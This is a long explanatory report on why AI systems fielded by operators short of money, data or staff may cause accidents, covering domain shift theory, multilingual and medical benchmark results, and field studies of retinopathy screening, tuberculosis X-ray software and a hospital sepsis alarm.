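# Accident risks from capable but poorly trained AI systems fielded by resource-constrained actors

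## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence for it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train general-purpose models that can write, translate and read images, and other organisations then use those models in medicine, transport, public administration and war. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Running one costs far less, so hospitals, ministries, small firms and armed forces that could never have built such a model can now use one. Some of them have very few engineers, few local records and little time for testing, and the worry is that serious AI accidents will concentrate among them.

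A hypothetical case illustrates the concern. A provincial health service wants help deciding which emergency calls need an ambulance first. It downloads a strong general model, trains it further on 400 past calls in the local language, and tests it on thirty more. The model does well, but the thirty calls include almost none of the rare emergencies in which a wrong ranking is fatal, and nobody on the staff knows how to test it more rigorously. The service starts using the model. Some months later, a caller describes a stroke in a rural dialect, the model ranks the call low, and the ambulance arrives too late.

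That death is an accident, meaning harm that an AI system causes without its operator intending it. The operator is whoever puts the system to use, here the health service, and the developer is whoever trained and released the model. The service relied on a borrowed model, meaning one that the operator did not train, whether it is downloaded, licensed or reached over the internet. This one was an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The extra training on 400 calls is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. Ranking emergency calls is a high-stakes use because an error can kill. A use is also high-stakes if an error can start or widen a conflict or disable essential services.

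The health service got the model through capability diffusion, the spread of an AI ability from the developers who first had it to many others. Assurance capacity did not spread with it. Assurance is the testing, monitoring, review and documentation that justify trusting a system in a given use, and assurance capacity is the people, data, equipment, money and authority needed to do that work and act on it. Without authority, an evaluator can find a fault but cannot stop the launch. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief from a non-profit body, reports that assurance has grown mainly in advanced economies and warns that many risks in developing countries go unaddressed. Money would not remove every obstacle. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* also lists the lack of a clear professional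 path into the work and companies' weak incentives to let outside evaluators see their models and documents.

### Accidents, misuse and negligence

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) makes the usual distinction between misuse and accidents. Misuse means that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as a fraudster cloning a voice to rob a pensioner. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

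Harm caused by negligence is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, treats intention as a spectrum, with many incidents in the middle where a developer or operator ignored an easily foreseeable harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents more narrowly, as happening despite good intentions and "reasonable safety practices", though it also lists inadequate testing among their causes. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk on the forum LessWrong, one reader took the post to mean that much of the danger lies in negligent events that nobody intended. In another comment, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

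This report uses "accident" in Shah's sense. If only careful operators could have accidents, an operator that skipped its tests could not have one, and the claim about under-tested systems would be false by definition.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example is a negligent accident at a well-funded company. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped a little, but they would have faced the same incentives.

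### Three shortages

A resource-constrained actor is an organisation or state that fields AI with too little money, data or skilled staff to fit the system to its use and test it there. The health service had little data and little capacity to test, and it depended on a model whose training it had not seen and could not change at the source. These problems make each other worse. A recorded call used for fine-tuning cannot also serve as a fresh test, and a model trained elsewhere needs more local testing because the operator knows less about it.

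But an actor can have one shortage without the others. A rich army may have good test ranges but almost no data from the war it expects to fight. A small logistics firm may have ten years of its own clean records but nobody who can evaluate a model. A large insurance company that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model, an example Hoffmann uses to explain who counts as a deployer, has money and data but still depends on OpenAI. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, called deployers "extremely vulnerable" because they rely on developers and infrastructure providers whatever they deploy. This is a single anonymous comment, but if it is right, dependence is a problem for nearly every operator and cannot by itself explain why poor ones would do worse.

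A study of one shortage supports only part of the claim. Evidence that models fail under domain shift, when the data they are used on differ from their training data, does not show that operators with few resources test less. Nor would a survey of tester shortages show that anyone was harmed.

### Haste before poverty

This concern developed in writing on military competition, where the feared cause of accidents was haste. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that states were not in an AI arms race, because identifiable American military spending on AI research was only about $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. But a state that *believes* it is racing may still cut testing short. Machine learning fails in ways that older test methods do not cover, and armed forces already tolerate many accidents, which accounted for nearly 32 per cent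 of American service deaths between 2006 and 2020. If commanders also fear that a rival will field a system first, they may accept one that they would otherwise have sent back. Scharre called the result a "race to the bottom" on safety, but granted that armed forces also have strong reasons to want equipment that works.

The article's best illustration is a non-AI case, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own downwash. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

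The Osprey case is decent evidence that skipped tests can kill, but it is not evidence that poor operators have more accidents, because the aircraft belonged to the best-funded armed forces in the world. That conclusion also requires assuming that a lack of money leaves the same gap in testing as a lack of time. This seems plausible, and poor operators may even be worse off, because the Osprey's managers knew which 70 tests they had not run, while the health service never listed the tests it had skipped.

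Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, came closer to a claim about weakness. They argued that countries may be more willing to use risky forms of autonomy when they fear losing their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This concerns a country's weakness relative to a rival rather than a small budget. The political scientist Scott Sagan's older argument about new nuclear states is closer still to the claim about resources.

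### Four claims

"Accidents concentrate among constrained operators" can mean at least four things. A simple decomposition separates them. For any group of operators over a year,

expected harm = number of deployments × chance of an accident per deployment × average harm per accident.

The four claims bear on different parts of it:

- Constrained operators have a higher accident rate. This concerns only the middle term.
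- They have the larger share of accidents. This concerns the first two terms multiplied together.
- They have the larger share of total harm, which takes all three.
- They have the larger share of catastrophes, meaning accidents above some very high level of harm. Here the average in the last term is not enough, and one has to know how often an accident is extreme.

"Larger share" means a larger share of accidents than the well-resourced group has. Asking whether constrained operators have more accidents than their share of deployments would predict only repeats the claim about rates.

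The following numbers are invented. Each operator runs one deployment.

| | Well-resourced operators | Constrained operators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 200 |
| Chance of an accident per year, each | 1% | 4% |
| Expected accidents per year | 0.05 | 8 |
| Harm per accident | 1,000 units | 10 units |
| Expected harm per year | 50 units | 80 units |
| Expected accidents above 500 units per year | 0.05 | 0 |

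The constrained group has four times the accident rate of the other group. It accounts for about 99 per cent of the accidents (8 of 8.05) and 62 per cent of the expected harm (80 of 130), but none of the accidents above 500 units of harm. A minister should therefore focus on the 200 in the constrained group if the main concern is total harm, or on the five in the other group if it is a single disaster.

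If the constrained operators were exactly as careful as the others, each with a 1 per cent chance of an accident, they would still have 98 per cent of the accidents because there are so many of them, but their share of the harm would fall to 29 per cent. A finding that most AI accidents happen at small operators would therefore be almost no evidence of how careful those operators are.

The catastrophe result is fragile for a different reason: it assumes that every accident in the constrained group is the same size. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of these accidents causes 600 units of harm and the rest cause about 4. The average is still about 10 units, and nothing else in the table changes, but the constrained group now has 0.08 accidents a year above 500 units, compared with 0.05 for the well-resourced group. It therefore accounts for 62 per cent of the catastrophes.

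The example also treats accidents as independent. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the danger of monoculture, in which one or a few models become dominant and their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, make the same point with a fleet of self-driving cars that share one image-recognition algorithm. If all 200 constrained operators used the same model, and each year carried a 4 per cent chance that one flaw would cause accidents at all of them, the expected harm would still be 80 units a year. But it would come as 2,000 units in about one year in 25, and none in the other years. That could be counted as 200 small accidents or as one catastrophe, and counting by common cause makes more sense for anyone worried about the worst years. The constrained group then goes from no catastrophes to 0.04 a year, still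 slightly fewer than the well-resourced group's 0.05, so the claim about catastrophes narrowly fails. But each of the constrained group's catastrophes does twice as much harm, and if the threshold for a catastrophe were 1,500 units instead of 500, only the constrained group would have any.

### What would settle them

Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for most risks. This limits the evidence for the four claims to different degrees.

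Estimating an accident rate requires a count of deployments as well as accidents, and hardly anyone has a count of deployments. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, found that reported AI incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. That rise could reflect less careful use, more use at the same level of care, or more reporters covering the subject. Scharre noted that accident rates are well known for mature technologies but unknown for new ones.

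Good evidence would also compare harm per decision rather than per deployment, for the same kind of system in the same use, at operators with and without the means to test it. One deployment at a national hospital chain may make a million decisions a year and one at a village clinic a thousand, so even if both take equal care with each decision, the chain will look far worse per deployment. If harm per decision did not differ between the two groups of operators, that would seriously weaken the claim. Reasoning from causes can't predict the result, because the risk factors that Arnold and Toner list point both ways. Untrained users are probably more common at poor operators, but competitive pressure, very fast systems and complicated machinery with many interacting parts are at least as common at rich ones.

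Testing a claim about these actors' share of accidents doesn't require a count of deployments, but it does require a reasonably complete record of accidents. The largest public collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 1,200 incidents when Hoffmann studied it. It depends on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents events that attract attention. A famous company's chatbot makes the news when it misbehaves, but people may never recognise a wrong ranking at a provincial ambulance service as an AI error. Even if large firms dominate the database, that is therefore weak evidence against the claim. Compulsory reporting, which Hoffmann recommends, would allow a fairer test if it covered small operators and recorded their resources. If their share of accidents stayed low under those conditions, the claim would be wrong. Hoffmann also found AI failures in 89 of 200 randomly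 chosen incidents, and took this as a sign that operators keep using AI for jobs it cannot yet do reliably. But Hoffmann sorted the incidents by mechanism, not by the operator's resources, so the result is compatible with the claim being true or false.

Calculating total harm requires a measure of severity that can be added up. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which helps with sorting, but the scores can't be added because nobody can say how many 2s equal a 5. Deaths, injuries or money lost would work better if the estimates were good. In the invented example, lowering the harm of a constrained actor's accident from 10 units to 6 is enough to give the well-resourced group the larger share of total harm. Harm also rises with the number of people a system affects. Hoffmann describes a language-testing company whose voice-recognition software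 flagged 97 per cent of test recordings as suspicious. Its reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. A few failures on that scale at large institutions could cause more harm than a great many at small ones.

Claims about catastrophes are the hardest to assess, because even a complete record can mislead. Someone who watched all the operators in the example for ten years would expect to see about 80 accidents in the constrained group, and would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing none among the five and naturally but wrongly concluding that the five are safe. Catalogues of feared risks cannot fill the gap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents, which attributed 35 per cent of them to intentional causes and 35 per cent to unintentional ones, but it does not record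 how likely or how severe any of them was. The remaining evidence is indirect: near misses, older dangerous technologies with longer records, and facts about who controls systems that could do great harm in one failure. The claim gains support if constrained operators run such systems, or share one flawed model in high-stakes uses. It loses support if a few well-funded organisations keep control of such systems.

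## Why do AI systems fail in places unlike those they were trained for?

A developer trains a model by adjusting it until its answers match a large set of examples, then tests it on more examples from the same source. A good score is evidence of how well the model will handle similar cases, but an operator's cases may be different. The hypothetical ambulance service never found out whether its rural calls differed from the developer's examples. Statisticians divide this kind of mismatch, called domain shift, into three types, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, uses the same division.

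In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. For example, callers may speak a different dialect, though a stroke is just as urgent, or a target-recognition system trained on desert photographs may encounter the same tanks in snow. In label shift, what the system is looking for becomes more or less common, but each case looks the same as before. This happens when a stroke detector moves from a specialist hotline, where one caller in five is having a stroke, to a general emergency line, where one in a hundred is. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. If an ambulance takes eight minutes to arrive in the city and fifty in the mountains, a call that can safely wait in the city may have to go first in the mountains, even if the caller uses the same words.

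### When the thing sought becomes rare

Label shift can ruin a detector's usefulness without changing the detector at all. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of strokes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90 per cent of other calls (its specificity). Of 1,000 hotline calls, 200 are strokes. The detector raises 180 true alarms, plus 80 false ones from the other 800 calls, so it is right in 180 of 260 alarms, or 69 per cent. Of 1,000 calls to the general line, only 10 are strokes. Now it raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and is right in 8 per cent. In general,

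share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × frequency) ÷ (sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency)).

Overall accuracy is 90 per cent on both lines, so the developer could honestly quote that figure to either. But a dispatcher who finds that eleven out of twelve alarms are false may well start to ignore them.

If the operator knew that only the frequency of strokes had changed, it could work out the new frequency from the number of alarms. This detector raises 100 alarms per 1,000 calls when nobody is having a stroke, and 8 more for each percentage point of strokes, so 108 alarms imply a frequency of 1 per cent. But 108 alarms would also appear if 20 per cent of callers were still having strokes and the detector, because of the dialect, caught only 14 per cent of them, giving 28 true alarms and 80 false ones. The detector misses one stroke per 1,000 calls in the first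 case and 172 in the second. The operator cannot distinguish the two cases by counting alarms. It needs labelled cases, meaning cases with a known right answer, and to get them someone has to find out what was actually wrong with a sample of the callers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled cases without some assumption about the kind of shift.

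### What an operator would need to know

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a model can do after a move. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a call is urgent:

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + ½ × divergence + λ

- The error in the old place is the share of wrong answers on cases like the training data. The developer's test measures it.
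- The divergence measures how different the inputs look to this type of model. Take any two decision rules that training could have produced, and count how often they disagree in each place. Half the divergence is the largest difference in disagreement rates that any such pair shows. Right answers play no part in this, so unlabelled records from both places are enough.
- λ (lambda) is the error of the best single rule for both places. Of all the rules that training could have produced, take the one with the smallest total error, and add its error in the old place to its error in the new one.

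The full theorem also includes a margin for unrepresentative samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The model's error in the new place is at most the best rule's error there plus the rate at which the model and the best rule disagree there. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the old place plus half the divergence. Their rate of disagreement in the old place is at most the sum of their errors there.

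Concept shift shows why λ matters. Suppose city and mountain callers say the same things in the same proportions, but a quarter of the calls need a different answer in the mountains. The divergence is zero, so comparing recordings from the two services would not reveal the difference. But any rule will get each of those calls wrong in at least one of the two places, so λ is at least 25 per cent, and a model that errs on 5 per cent of city calls must err on at least 20 per cent of mountain calls.

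To estimate λ, an operator needs labelled local cases, because it has to know how often some rule is wrong in the new place. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states that its counterpart of λ cannot be estimated without such labels, then assumes that the term is small and neglects it. Researchers can reasonably do that while they develop a method, but an ambulance service needs to find out whether the term is small.

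An operator who borrows a model usually can't measure the divergence either, because that takes a sample of the training inputs, and developers of large models seldom release their training data. The operator then knows only one of the three terms, and relies on the developer's report for it. This doesn't mean that the system will fail, since the bound gives only the maximum error. For large neural networks that maximum can easily exceed 100 per cent, so the bound is more useful as a list of what an operator would have to know than as a forecast.

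### Good scores for bad reasons

A model can also score well by relying on something that will be missing where it is used, which researchers call shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink was an excellent predictor in the training photographs. But the model is supposed to help with diagnosis, before anyone has drawn on the skin. Testing it on more photographs from the same clinics doesn't expose the shortcut, because they contain the same ink.

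D'Amour and colleagues studied a problem that arises even when the training data contain no such trap. Often the data do not determine which of many rules the model should learn. They call this underspecification and illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing, which depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, but not the two rates separately. Growth of 0.2 a day fits a transmission rate of 0.3 with ten days of infectiousness as well as it fits a rate of 1.2 with one day. The share of the population infectious at the peak is about 30 per cent in the first case and about 1.5 per cent in the second. An arbitrary starting value in the software can determine which forecast the model produces.

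The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. On the standard test the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures.

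They repeated the exercise with ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random starting values for fine-tuning. The copies performed similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. This evidence is weaker because it rests on only 287 images from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation. A hospital with the new camera could have received any of the ten copies, and it could not have told from the developer's test score whether its copy worked well.

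### How large the drops were

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with real shifts, because most earlier tests had used artificial ones such as recoloured digits. Each record lists its source, such as a hospital, camera or country. The researchers trained models on some sources and tested them on others. Cases from a new source may simply be harder, so where the data allowed, they also trained a model partly on data from the new source and tested it on the same cases. The difference between the two models' scores is then due to the shift.

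| Task in WILDS | What changed | Score without the shift | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in field photographs | Country | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Naming land use from satellite images, worst region | Year | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing method and class names in code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images (correlation with surveys) | Country | 0.60 | 0.45 |

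The tumour result is the best known, but it compares scores at different hospitals, so some of the drop may reflect harder images. The wealth task is more relevant to resource-constrained operators. People want to estimate wealth from satellite images because household surveys are expensive and much of the developing world lacks them, so the countries that most need the model are also the least able to check its estimates.

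Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models robust. None helped much on any of the tasks in the table, although all three improved the detection of toxic comments about minority groups. However, they chose the datasets because performance dropped, and they left out several real shifts that did little harm, such as the move from one category of product review to another. WILDS is therefore good evidence that shifts can substantially reduce performance, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Its models were also tiny by today's standards.

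### Have large pretrained models removed the problem?

Developers now train general models on huge collections of text and images before anyone adapts them to a task. This ought to help, since a model trained on such broad data should encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs. Language is a good test of this, because researchers can ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers.

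The best evidence for optimism comes from *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, in which Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models. They asked each question ten times per language and measured how much of a model's success in the source language, usually English, carried over to others, with a score of 1 meaning parity. The median score rose from 0.75 in older models to 0.93 in newer ones on exam-style questions in 29 languages, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on school mathematics in eleven. They found no such progress in recalling facts that Wikipedia records in only one language. They consider this less important because models can look facts up, but that is true only if the operator's system can search. They also warn that newer models may have seen the test questions during training.

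Bajpai and colleagues expected larger gaps in tasks with many steps, where errors compound, and *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) found them. It tested seven AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, on the same tasks in English and ten other languages. With three attempts allowed, every agent did worse outside English. The three proprietary models lost 8.8 to 9.9 percentage points, and the four open-weight models lost 11.9 to 18.4. An operator that can afford only a small open-weight model may therefore get a weaker model whose performance also drops more outside English.

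Allowing three attempts also overstates how well the agents would do in high-stakes uses such as emergency calls, where they would get only one. When working in another language, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 9.1 points if one success in three attempts was enough, 14.0 if it had a single attempt, and 17.5 if it had to succeed all three times. It could usually still do the task, but much less reliably.

Two things make these results less alarming. Caciolai and colleagues attributed only 55 per cent of Claude's gap to the model itself, and the rest to faulty translations of the test and mistakes by the automatic grader. Their averages also imply that, within one family of models, performance in other languages improved slowly relative to English. The smallest model succeeded about 55 per cent as often in other languages as in English, and the largest about 60 per cent as often. The gap still widened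 from 8.1 points to 12.7, because the larger model's success rate rose by more points in English.

All ten of those languages have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of written text. Results are worse for languages with little text. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, gives Claude Fable 5 a normalised score of 0.92 for Maltese on its hard items, but 0.65 for Kinyarwanda, 0.63 for Quechua and 0.62 for Fijian. GPT-5.5's scores follow much the same pattern. Scores in these languages are improving, in some cases quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.38 in Fijian. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which covers older models, found that every model did better in English than on average across 14 African languages. Scores tended to be higher for languages with more available data, and Wolof was among the weakest.

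A short local trial could easily miss such a weakness. *XLGoBench* (2026) used puzzles of adjustable difficulty, and models scored close to 100 per cent on the easy ones in every language. Gaps between languages appeared only at intermediate difficulty and were largest for Tamil and Telugu. An ambulance service that tested its model on thirty straightforward calls might see no difference between dialects.

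Pretraining hasn't eliminated the effects of shifts in images or tables of records either. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large models for tissue images. All ten strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, through staining and similar traces, and their errors in classifying cancers were often due to confusion with other images from the same hospital. These traces can mislead a model as the surgical ink did, but they are harder to see. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 such models, whose robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust, and correcting for the stains did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals. These are laboratory results, and trials in working clinics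 are better evidence of harm to patients.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine pretrained models for tabular data on three datasets, and all of them performed worse when the data came from a new setting. Models pretrained on real data did better in the new setting than those pretrained on synthetic data, but they had also done better in the original setting, and their performance dropped by about as much.

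Large models have reduced the problem a good deal where there is plenty of written material, but much less elsewhere. This is bad for the many resource-constrained operators who work in places with few records, because such places tend to be unfamiliar to the model and to provide few cases to test it on.

Developers' scores are still useful. Across their twenty models, Bajpai and colleagues found that accuracy in the source language predicted average accuracy in the others very closely. This is compatible with the results for the 50 image classifiers, because those had nearly identical scores to begin with. An operator choosing between a strong model and a weak one should usually take the strong one. But the operator can't tell from the score which of two strong models works in the local dialect, or whether either works well enough. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds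 that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

### Why a few hundred local examples can help or hurt

Fine-tuning on local cases is the obvious remedy, and Ben-David and colleagues analysed when it should work. Suppose training gives weight α to errors on local cases and 1 − α to errors on the large old dataset. The weighted error that training tries to reduce then differs from the true local error by at most

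(1 − α) × (½ × divergence + λ).

Putting all the weight on local cases removes the effect of the shift entirely. But if there are only 400 of them, the model can learn patterns that arose by chance. For example, every urgent call in the sample might happen to come from one district. The best weight depends on how different the two places are and how much data there is from each. The 400 local calls add little when the places are nearly alike, but they may help more than a great deal of old data when the places are very different.

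Adaptation can bring substantial gains. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports that one method, MERLIN, raised scores on a mathematics test in African languages by 12.9 percentage points. But MERLIN combines several stages of training and takes much more work than an afternoon's fine-tuning on 400 calls.

The danger is that a model tuned to a narrow sample loses some of the breadth that made it worth borrowing. If the 400 calls all came from the main town in daytime, fine-tuning may improve the model on such calls and worsen it on rural calls at night. According to *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025), fine-tuned image models usually do perform poorly after a further shift. A cheap remedy is to average the parameters of the original model with those of the fine-tuned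 one, which in earlier experiments kept much of the gain on familiar images and much of the robustness on unfamiliar ones. Averaging several fine-tuning runs also helped. The finished model costs no more to run, but the operator still needs labelled local cases to choose the blend. (Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards as well, which is a separate problem.)

How a model behaves in a new setting also depends partly on chance in training. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of a language model twenty times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The researchers then checked whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these leanings and the actual share of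 women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. An operator that fine-tunes once gets one model from such a range, and won't know where it falls without testing for that particular fault.

For some narrow jobs, a small system built for the task may be a better choice than an adapted general model. *AfroScope* (2026) compared three leading general models with small systems built only to identify African languages, and concluded that the general models were no substitute. A health service could use a small system like that to spot messages in a language its main model handles badly and pass them to a person.

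## What happens when medical AI is moved to clinics short of data and staff?

The best field evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have studied several AI systems as they moved from the laboratory into working clinics. One of the first was Google's software for grading photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) describes a test on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The software caught 97 per cent of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74 per cent for human graders, who raised slightly fewer false alarms.

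The developer had tested the software on Thai patients, but only with eye photographs clear enough to grade. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the software. In the first six months, it rejected 21 per cent of the nurses' 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. A clear photograph needs a wide pupil and therefore a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The software also ran on a remote server, and when one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients instead of 200.

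Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but at these clinics a rejected patient had to see a specialist on another day, sometimes a long way off. Nurses were frustrated at having to refer people whose photographs looked healthy to them. Some patients presumably never went. If no rejected patients went, and the software rejected sick patients as often as healthy ones, it would have found 97 per cent of the cases among the remaining 79 per cent of patients. That is 77 per cent of all cases, barely better than the human graders' 74 per cent. This is a rough worst case, since Beede and colleagues did not count missed disease, but it suggests that dim rooms could have cancelled most of the advantage measured in the laboratory.

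A later field study went better. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients and found the software 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists re-read every image as a precaution, but a clinic that adopts such software because it has no specialists would lack that safeguard.

### A score that each site has to interpret

Software for detecting tuberculosis scores how abnormal the lungs look on a chest X-ray, and anyone who scores above a chosen threshold gives sputum for a laboratory test. Some developers suggest a threshold, but *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* explains that users generally have to run a study to find the best one for their own setting.

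The score that computer-aided detection software gives a chest X-ray is not a probability of tuberculosis, and the same score can mean different things in different people. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in and around Kampala, Uganda. A man under 40 had a 2 per cent chance of testing positive for tuberculosis at a score of about 0.47, but a woman of 40 or over had the same chance only at 0.89, because tuberculosis was rarer among women and because older people more often had other lung damage. According to *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, programmes in South Africa and Bangladesh found that the ideal threshold score differed between settings, products and versions of the same product, so a software update can undo a site's calibration.

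Sung and colleagues estimated that, at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, the software caught 79 per cent of tuberculosis cases and raised false alarms for 5 per cent of people without the disease. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised these figures to 90 and 16 per cent. If about one person in 100 has tuberculosis, which is roughly what the study implies, then among 10,000 people the lower threshold finds 11 more of the 100 cases. This requires about 1,100 more laboratory tests, or around 100 for each extra case.

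*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières set its software's referral threshold in Tondo, a poor and crowded district of Manila. The team scored 641 old X-rays to find the threshold that would refer 35 per cent of people, as its radiologists had done. It started slightly lower, at 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5 per cent, but the laboratory could test only 30 of the 87 people screened on a busy day, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it raised the threshold again, to 32. Referrals then fell from 33 to 25 per cent of those screened, and confirmed cases fell from 4.9 to 4.2 per cent. If the people screened in the two periods were alike, the last change avoided about 80 referrals per 1,000 people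 screened but missed about seven cases.

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a more rigorous calibration method, but Carnimeo and colleagues point out that it requires a full research study, which many screening programmes cannot run. Their own simpler method still required the charity to send two staff to the manufacturer in the Netherlands for training, buy two more testing machines and hire technicians.

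A programme that skips calibration may never learn how many cases it missed. Even the Ugandan study took no sputum from most of the 83 per cent of people who scored below 0.1, and assumed that one in 1,000 of them would test positive. If the true figure were three in 1,000, the manufacturer's threshold would have caught 66 per cent of cases instead of 79. A small clinic that tests only the people its software flags cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

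WHO (2021) recommended that tuberculosis screening programmes may use software instead of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) kept it. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO approved the six products in June 2025 after an independent evaluation. People who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before treatment, and WHO does not yet recommend the software for children under 15. Swiss TPH's *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026), a summary of a trial in Lesotho and South Africa, reports that the software helped to find tuberculosis even in people without typical symptoms.

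### Do well-equipped hospitals do any better?

Well-equipped hospitals have had failures at least as bad. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. When given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, both chosen at random, the model scored the one with pneumonia higher 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but only 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from Indiana. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

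The model had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every other one would have scored 86 per cent without using any information about the lungs. The model could identify the hospital from traces in the images, and a network trained to tell the two sources apart did so almost perfectly.

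That was an experiment, but American hospitals were already relying on a sepsis alarm sold by Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software. The alarm is meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. It also went off in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. On the measure that Zech and colleagues used, it scored 63 per cent, below the 76 to 83 per cent that Epic had reported.

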